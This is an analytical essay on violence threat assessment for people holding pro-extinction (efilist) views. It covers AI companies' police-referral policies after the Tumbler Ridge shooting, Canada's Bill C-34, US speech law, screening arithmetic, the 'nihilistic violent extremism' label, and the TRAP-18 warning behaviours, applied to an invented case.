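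The filing also says that when ChatGPT repeatedly steered her towards safer ground after an update in autumn 2025, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI had banned her first account by then, so this must have happened on another one, which the company says it did not know about until after the shooting. The chatbot was evidently responding to warning signs, but these never led OpenAI's investigators to her.

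Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

### How OpenAI decides whom to report

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, automated tools first scan what users write and how they behave. These tools include blocklists, classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories) and AI models that reason about a conversation. Trained reviewers then read the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and consider any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on or ban the user.

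A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against "structured criteria" and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. The process resembles structured professional judgement, but the post does not list the criteria, so outsiders cannot compare them with an instrument such as TRAP-18. The investigators also have much less information than a threat assessment team, which can interview the person, talk to the family and check for weapons.

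The main change to the criteria since June 2025 is in how much a user has to reveal. O'Leary wrote that they now allow for users who may be about to commit an attack but never discuss its target, means and timing. This is a clear improvement because few attackers give such specific warnings, so a rule that depends on them would miss most attackers even if they all used ChatGPT.

O'Leary also stated that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. This offers limited reassurance, because everyone now knows what that user went on to do. A better test would be to apply the new criteria to every account that OpenAI banned for violence in June 2025, with the names hidden, and count the referrals. The criteria would look sensible if they produced 20 referrals, but the police could not follow up 20,000.

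In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary said the work with outside experts dated from "several months" earlier, so OpenAI had probably begun revising its criteria before the shooting. She did not mention any review of people the company had already banned under the old criteria. Such a review would have been an obvious way to find the shooter, and it would be worth doing whenever a company changes its rules.

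### What companies have reported since

In a post published on 30 October 2026, "Community safety report and new protections for teens", OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year and that these had helped disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to an arrest, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

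OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals is at most about one per million users. That is still many more than the 28 emergency requests for user data from governments that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists for the first half of 2026. The page also lists 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, which American companies are legally required to make, but gives no count of referrals about violence.

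OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he planned to attack police officers and kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. The dates imply that he was arrested in June, so his case is not one of the 200.

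The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a man spent nearly eight weeks in custody because of things he typed to a chatbot. Companies should send both sides of the conversation when they make a referral, because investigators need the chatbot's replies to tell the difference. The replies can show whether the user was following a story that the chatbot proposed or kept returning to a plan of his own.

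Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee judged the threat credible, and the company told the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony. According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude as a kind of diary.

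Her comment shows how chatbots blur the definition of leakage, which excludes private diaries. A user may think of a chatbot as a diary, but the company's staff can read the conversation, so a private thought becomes a communication to a third party whenever a classifier flags it. People probably write more frankly in something they take for a diary. This makes the conversations valuable as evidence, but it also means they contain many violent thoughts that the writer would never have spoken aloud or acted on. The Palm Springs bomber had also used an AI chatbot.

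OpenAI also has measures that stop short of calling the police. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, adds that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. The alert gives the warning to someone who knows the child, while ending the conversation informs only the user.

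On 3 December, the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters signed by 21 prosecutors from across the United States to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other firms. They asked the companies to have humans review high-risk conversations about firearms, to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams, and to adopt a "crisis protocol" that a user cannot cancel by claiming to be role-playing. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) notes that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, but it sets that threshold itself and can change it at any time.

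### What the law requires

American courts have not yet decided whether an AI company must warn anyone. The closest precedent is the duty of psychotherapists, which dates from the California Supreme Court's 1976 *Tarasoff* decision. A therapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person may have to take steps to protect that person. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. Weichel (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss those suits. It has made a similar argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

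OpenAI is only partly comparable to a therapist. A therapist meets the patient, has clinical training and sees a few dozen people, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and has never met them. But OpenAI chose to monitor conversations for violence and to have staff judge them, so it can hardly claim it had no way of noticing. Even if the courts extended the therapist's duty to chatbots, it would be of little use against someone who wants humanity to end, because the duty usually depends on a victim who can be identified and warned, and such a person threatens everybody.

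The only significant ruling so far concerns OpenAI's request to keep the quoted conversations out of public view. OpenAI cited privacy, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits what companies may disclose about users' messages. Judge Jacqueline Corley allowed only narrow redactions, so the public will be able to assess for itself what the reviewers saw. IT之家 reported that she noted neither the RCMP nor any other public body in British Columbia had asked her to seal the material.

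The Stored Communications Act has an exception that lets a provider give messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. This exception may partly explain why companies write "imminent" into their rules. If so, a company that wanted to refer people earlier would need legislators to make clear that the law allows it.

Canada's Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a large social media or chatbot service should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because it doesn't require an imminent attack or an identifiable victim.

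But these would be guidelines, and the bill contains no duty to report. It also states that companies need not search proactively for harmful content. They would have to send the Commission a safety plan giving their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, as well as how many notifications they made, which agencies received them and the circumstances. Most of this would be public, but not the circumstances or anything that might prejudice an investigation. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* concludes that the aim is to make companies publish their policies and figures so that the public can judge them.

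The bill would also require a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. The bill is not yet law. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so some version will probably pass.

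### How low the threshold should be

The best argument for a lower threshold is that a company sees only one part of a person's life. A reviewer who reads violent fantasies cannot tell whether the writer owns a gun, has attacked somebody before or has just lost a job. The police may know some of this, and a threat assessment team can find out the rest, but the company has to alert them first. Banning the user without a referral is perhaps the worst response, because it reveals the company's concern to the user but not to anyone who could help. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that leaving these decisions to companies means that "the only people looking at safety systems" are the people who make money from them.

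One argument against a low threshold for referring people to the police is that mistaken referrals can do harm. A visit from armed officers is frightening and occasionally fatal, especially for someone in a mental health crisis, and a person who is arrested can lose a job or custody of a child even if prosecutors drop the case. Very few people who write about violence will ever attack anyone, so a low threshold would send officers mostly to harmless people, many of them novelists, people with intrusive thoughts, or people who were briefly angry.

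Reporting also raises a privacy objection, which applies even if no police visit goes wrong. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill engages. A government that could not lawfully read everyone's conversations might get much the same result by requiring companies to read them and report. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* supports regulating chatbots but warns against making reporting the first step, partly for these reasons. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues on his blog (2026) for starting with rules that make companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. An opinion article in the Epoch Times on the bill's chatbot rules predicts that companies facing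 unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will put avoiding those penalties first. They would then report too many people, since a company would rarely be penalized for a needless police visit but might be penalized heavily for a missed attack.

Someone who is ashamed of violent thoughts may find it easier to describe them to a chatbot than to a doctor, and a good response might persuade him to see one. But if he expects the company to call the police, he may say nothing, switch to another service or run a model privately, where no company can see the conversation. Nobody has measured how common this is. Van Rootselaar did move to other tools, but because of ChatGPT's answers rather than fear of a referral, so her case is only weak evidence that reporting drives users away.

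These objections are strong reasons not to report people for dark or violent subject matter, but much weaker reasons not to report people who say they intend to hurt someone. Companies should keep requiring some sign of intent, but stop requiring that an attack be imminent or that the user reveal a plan. Under this rule, a company would not report an efilist for writing every day that sentient life ought to end, but it would report him if he wrote that he had decided to kill people, even if he named no place or date.

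A lower threshold is also easier to justify if the response is milder. Most referrals that show intent but no immediate danger should go to a threat assessment team or a mental health crisis team, which can begin with a phone call or a conversation with the family. But many places have no such team, and a company in San Francisco may not know whom to call in a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI has promised Canada direct points of contact with its police, which should save time, but whether a trained person then takes up the case depends on the local police.

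### Which figures would show whether referrals work

The number of referrals shows how active a company is, but not whether the referrals prevent violence. The number would also rise if reviewers became careless. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include "relevant data", but the company has not committed to particular figures.

The most useful figures would show what the police found after each referral. They could record whether they already knew the person, whether the person had weapons or had made preparations, and whether the case ended in no action, treatment, supervision or a charge. An arrest alone is weak evidence that an attack was prevented, because in Florida a written threat is a crime whether or not the writer meant to carry it out. The police would have to send these results back to the company or to a regulator,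 which Bill C-34's reporting rules don't require.

Companies should also publish how many users they banned for violence without referring them, and how many of those users later attacked someone or faced charges for violence. Tumbler Ridge is one such case, and the public knows of it only because the attack was terrible. Without these numbers, a company could report that nearly all its referrals were justified while missing most of the dangerous people on its service.

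The harm to people reported by mistake also needs counting. This includes how many visits involved force, detention or forced hospital treatment, and in how many of those the police found no danger. It would be easy to publish the time from the first flag to the referral, and from the referral to the first contact with the person.

The strongest evidence would come from cases near the threshold for referral. Researchers with secure access could compare users whom reviewers narrowly decided to refer with users they narrowly decided not to, and follow both groups for several years. Because attacks are so rare, the study would also have to count assaults, weapons offences, suicide attempts and similar outcomes. It would also provide the comparison group that research on leakage lacks. Bill C-34 would let accredited research organisations apply for access to companies' data, but the data inventories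 they could choose from would exclude conversations, and companies could not disclose the circumstances of a police notification. The study would therefore need companies to cooperate voluntarily or Parliament to amend the bill.

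## Separating belief from intent

A report about someone with pro-extinction views first gets a short review to decide whether it warrants a full assessment, because no police force could carry one out for everyone who has written that humanity should die out. The reviewer tries to establish whether the person has only described a belief or has also shown some intention of acting on it.

### Is the belief itself a danger sign?

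Analysts disagree about how much weight the belief should carry. In *Efilist Bombing*, an assessment for the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, Shields concluded that the efilist movement lacks the intent to commit violence and has little capability to do so. Shields therefore judged the threat to be low and thought the Palm Springs bombing looked more like an isolated case than the start of a campaign, but allowed that another lone attacker could emerge from the same online circles.

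Pozzoli is more worried, mainly because of what prominent efilists have said. He reports that calls for violence in efilist communities often target pregnant women and come with extreme misogyny. He names no one, but the Long Beach Post found examples in the videos of Gary Mosher, who coined the word "efilism". "You want to make something go extinct? You have to kill the generation," Mosher says in one of them. He adds that he doesn't prefer violence but considers it necessary.

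Many people with related views reject violence outright. After the bombing, a moderator of several antinatalist forums told Gizmodo that their philosophy was "explicitly one of non-violence" and that they hoped the clinic would rebuild and reopen. The moderator also said that each person should make their own reproductive decisions. An efilist, who wants every birth to stop, can't easily say that, so the statement is better evidence about antinatalists than about efilists. In remarks quoted by The Intercept, Mosher denounced the attack and described lonely and despondent people who "have low investment in their existence" as dangerous. According to The Independent, users of the more moderate childfree and antinatalist forums had been warning about the danger for some time.

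Both sides of this dispute could be right, because a belief can make an attack many times more likely even if nearly everyone who holds it is harmless. The banned forum r/efilism had about 12,000 members. If the Palm Springs bomber was one of them, and no other member has attacked anyone, the rate is one attacker in 12,000. *The Base Rate Study* uses a dataset of 125 lone-actor terrorists from the United States, Europe and Australia over 26 years. Even if the dataset missed most such attackers, the rate in those populations would be below one in a million.

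The comparison is very rough. A single attack is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 2,000 and one in several hundred thousand, and the estimate is biased upwards because the bombing prompted it. Efilists still seem likely to be more dangerous on average than the general public, though the great majority will almost certainly never attack anyone. The belief is a reason to read a worrying report more carefully, but it is not enough to open a case.

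### Does "extinction would be good" commit anyone to imposing it?

The belief that human extinction would be good is a judgment about an outcome, not about what anyone should do. To get from that belief to an attack, a person needs at least two further premises: that a good enough outcome justifies killing people who want to live, and that the attack would bring extinction closer.

The antinatalist philosophers Benatar and Häyry both reject the first premise. *Introducing bipolar pessimism* explains that Benatar considers both life and death bad, though he thinks death is sometimes a benefit. On this view, killing someone usually adds a second harm to the harm of being born. But an efilist who thinks only the total amount of suffering matters has no obvious reason to require consent, and may accept the premise.

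Even that efilist should have trouble with the second premise. The Palm Springs bomb injured four people and destroyed no embryos, since the clinic stored them elsewhere. Reddit then closed the forum where efilists had made their case. By an efilist's own standard, the attack caused suffering and prevented little or none. The bomber thought otherwise, because he hoped the attack would draw attention to his ideas. His argument was poor, but he acted on it, so an assessor can't assume someone is safe because their belief doesn't logically lead to violence.

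Baumgartner reports a stronger reading of efilism from the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, who says it claims a moral imperative to destroy sentient life. Some efilists do talk this way. Others would press the red button in their thought experiment but do not believe such a button exists, so they only argue. If one of them came to think he had found a real button, he would lose that reason for holding back. An assessor therefore needs to know whether this person thinks killing without consent is justified and what he thinks one person could achieve. A change in either belief matters more than how bleak his view of life is, which may have been the same for ten years.

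### The arithmetic of screening

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a forum has 10,000 members, of whom 2 will carry out an attack. A first screen of everyone's posts catches 80% of future attackers and wrongly flags 1% of the other members. On average, it will flag 1.6 future attackers and 100 people who would never attack, so fewer than 2% of those it flags are future attackers.

If a second check uses different information, such as a call to a relative or a search of police records, and keeps 90% of the true alarms but only 5% of the false ones, about 1.4 attackers and 5 harmless people remain. Attackers then make up about 22% of those still flagged, up from a smaller share after the first check. But the two steps together miss 28% of attackers, because both steps flag only 72% (90% of 80%).

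The same result is easier to adjust when expressed as odds. Before any screening, the odds that a member is a future attacker are about 1 to 5,000. The first screen flags attackers 80 times as often as other people, and the second check keeps them 18 times as often. Multiplying the starting odds by 80 and then by 18 gives 1,440 to 5,000, which is again a probability of about 22%. This multiplication is valid only if the two checks make their mistakes independently.

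The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Dangerous share after first screen | Dangerous share after second check | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 22% | 28% |
| 20 future attackers instead of 2 | 14% | 74% | 28% |
| 2 attackers among 100,000 members | 0.2% | 3% | 28% |
| First screen wrongly flags 5% | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |
| First screen catches every attacker | 2% | 26% | 10% |
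| Second check keeps half the false alarms | 1.6% | 3% | 28% |

Catching every attacker at the first screen hardly changes the share of flagged people who are dangerous, because the false alarms come from the 9,998 people who are not attackers. That share depends far more on the number of attackers and the rate of false alarms. The most common failure in practice is probably the one in the last row, where a second reviewer just rereads the same posts. That reviewer will tend to find the same dark jokes alarming, so the extra step will add very little.

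Whether 22% is high enough depends on the response. If about six people are flagged and one or two of them are planning murder, a visit to each is justified, but a one-in-five chance is far too low to justify detaining anyone. Some of the people flagged wrongly will be thinking of suicide, and a careful visit may help them.

### How common "risk factors" are

Real indicators are much weaker than the ones in this illustration. *The Base Rate Study* put its most sensitive questions directly to 706 members of the public. Of these, 12.8% said they had expressed a desire to hurt others, 19.6% had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, 6.8% had committed an act of violence as an adult and 3.3% had access to a stockpile of weapons. In the full sample of 2,108 people, 22.6% knew of someone else's extremist ideology.

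Expressing a desire to hurt others sounds like an excellent warning sign, and British police files show that 73.5% of lone actors had done so. But that is less than six times the rate that the public admitted to, compared with the factor of 80 assumed above. If a team used this indicator alone on the imaginary forum, it would flag about 1,280 harmless members along with one or two attackers. (The comparison is loose, because the survey relied on people's own answers and the police figure on officers' records.)

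Adding indicators helps, but perhaps less than expected. If a desire to hurt others and access to a stockpile of weapons were unrelated in the general population, about 42 people in every 10,000 would have both. If everyone with access to a stockpile had also voiced such a desire, 330 would.

Stress is an even poorer guide. Members of the public reported an average of 5.3 of the stressful experiences on the researchers' list, while the terrorists had an average of 3.2 on record. Part of the difference must come from the sources, since newspaper profiles of bombers rarely mention experiences such as a friend breaking a promise. A recent loss may still matter a great deal in a particular case, but it doesn't distinguish that case from thousands of others. The survey also used an unrepresentative paid online panel of people aged 18 to 50, so the percentages could be quite inaccurate.

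These studies compare terrorists with ordinary people. A team sorting reports about efilists has a harder job, because everyone on its list already holds an extreme view. Stefanska and Carter (2026), in *More alike than unlike?*, made a more relevant comparison, between 79 violent and 84 non-violent men imprisoned in England and Wales for extremist offences. The violent men were more likely to have been violent before, to have had relationship difficulties and to hold attitudes that favoured violence. Major mental disorder was more common in the non-violent group, which is a good reason not to treat a diagnosis as evidence of intent. However, some of the "non-violent" men had incited or threatened violence. And because all 163 men had committed a crime, the study can't show how either group differs from people who hold extreme views and obey the law.

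### What the law protects

In the United States, the First Amendment protects almost everything that efilists write about extinction. The leading case is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of taking revenge on the government. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. It is therefore legal to publish an essay arguing that humanity should one day be sterilised by force, but not to urge an angry crowd outside a clinic to burn it down now.

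Under the separate test for threats, the words must first express a serious intention to commit violence. "Everyone should die" expresses a wish, while "I am going to burn down the clinic on Main Street" could well be a crime. Prosecutors must also show that the sender was at least reckless, meaning that he knew there was a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway. The Supreme Court set this requirement in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of which told her to die. The Court set aside his conviction because the state had proved only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

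Both decisions restrict what the state can punish, but they don't stop a forum member from reporting a post, or an officer from knocking on a door and asking to talk. A prosecutor can also use lawful writings as evidence of motive if the writer later attempts an attack. But officers usually can't search a home or seize a computer on the basis of opinions alone, because a warrant requires probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. At this stage they depend heavily on the person and the family being willing to talk.

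The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) draw a similar line in their definitions. They state that "generalized philosophic embrace of violent tactics" does not constitute violent extremism (FBI and DHS, 2022). Someone who says he would press the red button appears to fall on the lawful side of that line.

British police can step in sooner. Britain's terrorism laws make it an offence to prepare for an attack, to collect information useful for one, or to encourage terrorism indirectly, including by glorifying it in a way that invites others to copy it. A writer can commit the last offence through recklessness, without intending to encourage anyone. An efilist in Britain who praised the Palm Springs bombing as an example to follow could be prosecuted for a post that would be legal in California, though he could still say that extinction would be good. Stefanska and Carter summarise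 legal scholars' objections that these offences are too vague for people to know what they forbid and may discourage lawful political speech. People who are afraid to write on a forum are also unlikely to report another member.

### "Nihilistic violent extremism"

In spring 2025 the FBI began using a new category in court documents, nihilistic violent extremism (NVE). It covers people who commit crimes for "political, social, or religious goals" that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire to make society collapse through indiscriminate chaos and destruction. One of the first people given this label was Nikita Casap, a Wisconsin teenager accused of murdering his parents as part of a plan to assassinate President Trump. The FBI has used it most often for 764, an online network whose members blackmail children into harming themselves and producing sexual images. The FBI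 also said the Palm Springs bomber had "nihilistic ideations".

The category has since become a large part of the FBI's work. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that the bureau's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told Congress in November that it had more than 1,474 pending NVE cases, after a rise of about 85% this year. These are investigations, and many probably concern child abuse rather than planned attacks.

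Earlier figures don't form a reliable trend with this one. ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025) reported a total of 250 for one network. Baumgartner misreports this as 250 cases in each of 55 field offices, which would total nearly 14,000. NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) reported over 350 in December 2025 for 764 and other NVE groups. If the 85% refers to pending cases, the FBI must have started this year with about 800 of them, so it was presumably counting something different.

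Supporters of the category say it fills a gap. Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* cites a review of federal cases that found more than two dozen earlier arrests that would have fitted the definition, and argues that investigators in different offices need a common term for them. Ware (2025), in *A Terrorism of Vengeance*, thinks the category suits many recent attacks, including school shootings that officials do not usually count as terrorism. These arguments have some merit. A teenager who wants to kill strangers and become famous for it is dangerous whether or not he has a political programme, and an agency that sorts its cases by ideology may have no category for him.

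Clifford (2026), in *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing*, wants to drop the term. He argues that it contradicts itself, because a nihilist believes that nothing has value or purpose, while the official definition requires a political, social or religious goal. He says it also lumps together neo-Nazis, who have such goals, and blackmailers, who mostly want sexual gratification and status. He has also seen people linked to 764 boasting that the government now ranks them with Islamic State. In *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, the journalist Klippenstein calls the label a euphemism that shifts attention away from right-wing and white nationalist violence. Just Security's article calls this criticism overstated but the concern partly justified, since officials applied the label to Casap even though he had allegedly said that he wanted to "save the white race".

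Researchers also disagree about what nihilistic violent extremism (NVE) covers. *How the NVE Tracker Defines NVE*, published by the extremism research group PERIL, sorts the definitions in use into four types. Some writers deny that NVE exists, some restrict it to attackers with no ideology, some allow an ideology if it is incoherent or superficial, and some, including the FBI, include attackers with real ideological goals. PERIL's database held 389 incidents on 6 November 2026, and the narrower definitions would exclude some of them.

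People with pro-extinction views fit poorly into the category of nihilistic violent extremism (NVE). An efilist thinks that suffering is objectively bad and that ending it would be objectively good, which is close to the opposite of nihilism. *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, a Just Security article by researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, notes that posts attributed to the Palm Springs bomber called nihilists "sociopathic". It classifies his attack as ideological because he chose a fertility clinic to serve a moral aim. That seems right. An officer who files an efilist under NVE may look for links to 764 and an obsession with school shooters, and pay too little attention to what the person believes about consent or which places he associates with birth. The bomber did take an interest in the Sandy Hook shooter, though, so asking about school shooters would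 have had some value.

The FBI's definition of a nihilistic violent extremist requires criminal conduct, and PERIL counts a case only after a charge, a court-approved risk protection order or an attack. An opinion about human extinction does not meet either standard.

### What justifies a full assessment

A feature helps separate intent from belief if attackers often show it and peaceful people with the same beliefs almost never do. The most obvious is a chosen target, which can be a person, a building, an event or a type of place that the attacker has begun to narrow down. An efilist may write about "breeders" for years, but he has no innocent reason to find out when the staff of a particular clinic arrive for work.

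Preparation is at least as serious, because it takes time and money and is harder to explain away as a joke. It includes getting a weapon, visiting a possible site, or testing something that could hurt people. Some of these acts are legal and have ordinary explanations, and in much of the United States gun ownership alone is weak evidence of intent. Buying a gun is more worrying when the person wrote a week earlier that argument has failed.

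A deadline suggests that a wish has become a plan. The person may give a date, or say that people will understand after the summer. Giving away possessions, making arrangements for a pet or recording a farewell can imply an unstated deadline. These are also warning signs of suicide, so they need a quick response even if he has never mentioned hurting anyone else.

Any one of these, combined with pro-extinction views, should be enough for a full assessment. An imminent date or a weapon being taken to a target is an emergency for the police. *The Base Rate Study* gives some support for preferring features of this kind to background traits. It found the widest gap between terrorists and the public in sensitive indicators about the person's current situation, of which terrorists had an average of 1.60 and the public 0.10.

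However, few attackers reveal a target, preparations or a date, so a team that waits for these details would miss many of them. A plain statement of intent should therefore be enough, as it should be for a company's referral. Praise for an earlier attack, or a new insistence that nobody's consent matters, is weaker evidence. It justifies the second check from the arithmetic above, in which the team calls someone who knows the person and searches for previous violence. If the team finds nothing worrying, it should record what it learned and close the report, so that whoever receives the next one can see whether anything has changed.

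## Assessing and managing a person of concern

Once a report has passed the first review, a threat assessment team judges how urgent the case is and what would make violence less likely. In an invented case, Daniel is 29, lives alone in an American city and has argued for efilism online for six years. He loses his job in March. In May he tells his sister that argument has failed and that he has "picked a place", and she calls the police. The officer who takes the call passes the case to a team of police officers and mental health professionals.

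### Gathering information

The team first has to find out whether it has time to investigate. If Daniel is on his way somewhere with a weapon, officers need to find him immediately. Otherwise the team can take a day or two to speak to people who see different parts of his life. His sister can repeat his exact words and describe how he has changed. A former manager can explain how he left his job, and police records may show earlier violence. Any of these sources can mislead. His sister may be frightened and the manager may want to justify a dismissal, so the team looks for facts that more than one source confirms.

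Daniel's posts alone would not be enough to assess him. Brugh, Desmarais and Simons-Rudolph (2020), in *Application of the TRAP-18 Framework to U.S. and Western European Lone Actor*, used public sources to rate 77 jihadist lone actors on the 18 items of TRAP-18, the main assessment instrument for lone-actor terrorism. On average, they lacked the information to rate half of the items. In 71% of cases, they could not tell whether the person had leaked his plans. Their sources included news reports and court records that mostly appear only after an attack or an arrest, so a team with only forum posts would probably do worse.

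The team therefore needs to talk to Daniel, though he can usually refuse. A good interviewer asks what has happened to him lately and lets him explain his views without trying to refute them. The most important questions are whether he thinks killing people without their consent is justified, what he believes one person could achieve, and whether he has thought about killing himself or anyone else. He may lie, but the team can check many of his answers against what his sister and others have said.

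### The eight warning behaviours

TRAP-18 is a form of structured professional judgement. The assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown, starting with the eight warning behaviours because these tend to appear closer to an attack.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Possible sign in Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack | He has been watching a clinic where he has no appointment |
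| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while work or relationships suffer | He argues about efilism all night and has stopped seeing friends |
| Identification | Seeing himself as a fighter for a cause, or as like earlier attackers | He starts calling himself a soldier |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the target, often to test whether he is capable of it | He attacks a stranger, having never been violent before |
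| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | After weeks indoors, he goes out daily on errands he won't explain |
| Leakage | Telling a third party that he intends to do harm | He tells his sister he has picked a place |
| Last resort | Believing that violence is the only option left and must happen soon | He says argument has failed and time is short |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | He writes to the clinic that its staff will die |

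*The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)* (Allely and Wicks, 2022) reviews 17 articles on the instrument, 6 case studies and 11 empirical articles. The case studies show what some of its items look like in practice. Anis Amri, who drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, visited the market seven times in the weeks before, which is pathway behaviour. The man who shot six women at a yoga studio in Tallahassee, Florida, in 2018 was unemployed and sedentary, but two days before the attack he drove more than four hours to the city, which the researchers counted as an energy burst. They found no leakage in his case.

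Fixation is the hardest item to apply to someone with a philosophy. A professor who has written about extinction for twenty years is preoccupied with it, but is not fixated in this sense unless the preoccupation is growing and the rest of his life is deteriorating. Identification is probably more informative because it concerns who the person thinks he is. In *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence*, Meloy summarises a study he and colleagues did of the order in which the items appeared in 125 lone-actor terrorists. Fixation typically came before identification, which he calls a powerful predictor of increased risk. The order helps assessors decide what to watch for in someone who is already fixated. But everyone in the study was a terrorist, so it cannot show how many fixated people come to see themselves as soldiers.

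Some warning behaviors are defined more broadly than their names suggest. *Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors* (Deisinger, 2021), a training handout on a Virginia state website, counts a message as a direct threat if it expresses even a wish to harm the target or people symbolically associated with it. An email telling a maternity ward that everyone there ought to be dead could qualify, although the same sentence on a forum would not. Brugh and colleagues found novel aggression in only one of their 77 cases, so it is rare or at least rarely visible.

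### The ten longer-term characteristics

The other ten items describe a person's circumstances and history. Three concern beliefs and emotions. The first is a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, in which someone connects his own loss or humiliation to the suffering of others. The second is an ideology that justifies his intention to act. The third is a change in thinking and emotion, in which he starts preaching instead of arguing, loses his sense of humour and comes to feel contempt or disgust for those who disagree.

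Three more factors involve relationships. They are rejection by a group the person wanted to join, dependence on an online community, and never having formed a lasting sexual relationship. Another three are a serious setback at work, a major mental disorder, and previous criminal violence. The last is creativity, which means planning a kind of attack that nobody has carried out recently or that others are likely to copy.

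Many peaceful efilists would show several of these characteristics. They are outraged by suffering, and they probably discuss their views mostly online because few people share them. The ideology item should not apply to them, because it requires beliefs that justify an intention to act. An assessor who marks it as present for anyone with extreme opinions is misusing the instrument. For Daniel, the change in thinking and emotion is the most useful of the ten because it compares him with his own past. His sister will have noticed if he used to enjoy good objections to his views and now calls everyone who raises one a monster.

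It is also unclear which characteristics matter most for people with pro-extinction views. Among extremist offenders in England and Wales, Stefanska and Carter found that violent Islamists were more likely than non-violent ones to hold attitudes that favoured violence, while violent right-wing offenders differed from non-violent ones more in their antisocial behaviour and earlier violence. There are too few cases to make the same comparison for efilists.

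### Why the items are not added up

A team uses a TRAP-18 assessment to decide how urgently to act. Even one warning behaviour calls for active management, which means intervening now. If the team finds only a cluster of longer-term characteristics, it monitors the case and reviews it regularly. Some combinations of these characteristics can justify active management even without a known warning behaviour, especially a grievance, an ideology and a change in thinking together. Daniel has shown leakage and last resort behaviour, so the team should act the same day.

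A total score would be misleading because the items differ so much in seriousness. A lonely man with a failed career, a history of depression and no offline friends might meet four items and be no danger to anyone, while a man who meets only one might be planning to attack a clinic within days.

A total also depends on how much the team knows, so ranking people by their totals would tend to put the best-documented person at the top. In the study by Brugh and colleagues, American lone actors had an average of 7.3 items present and Europeans 5.7, but the Americans also had fewer items marked unknown, probably in part because FBI sting operations against nine of them had produced detailed records of what they said and did.

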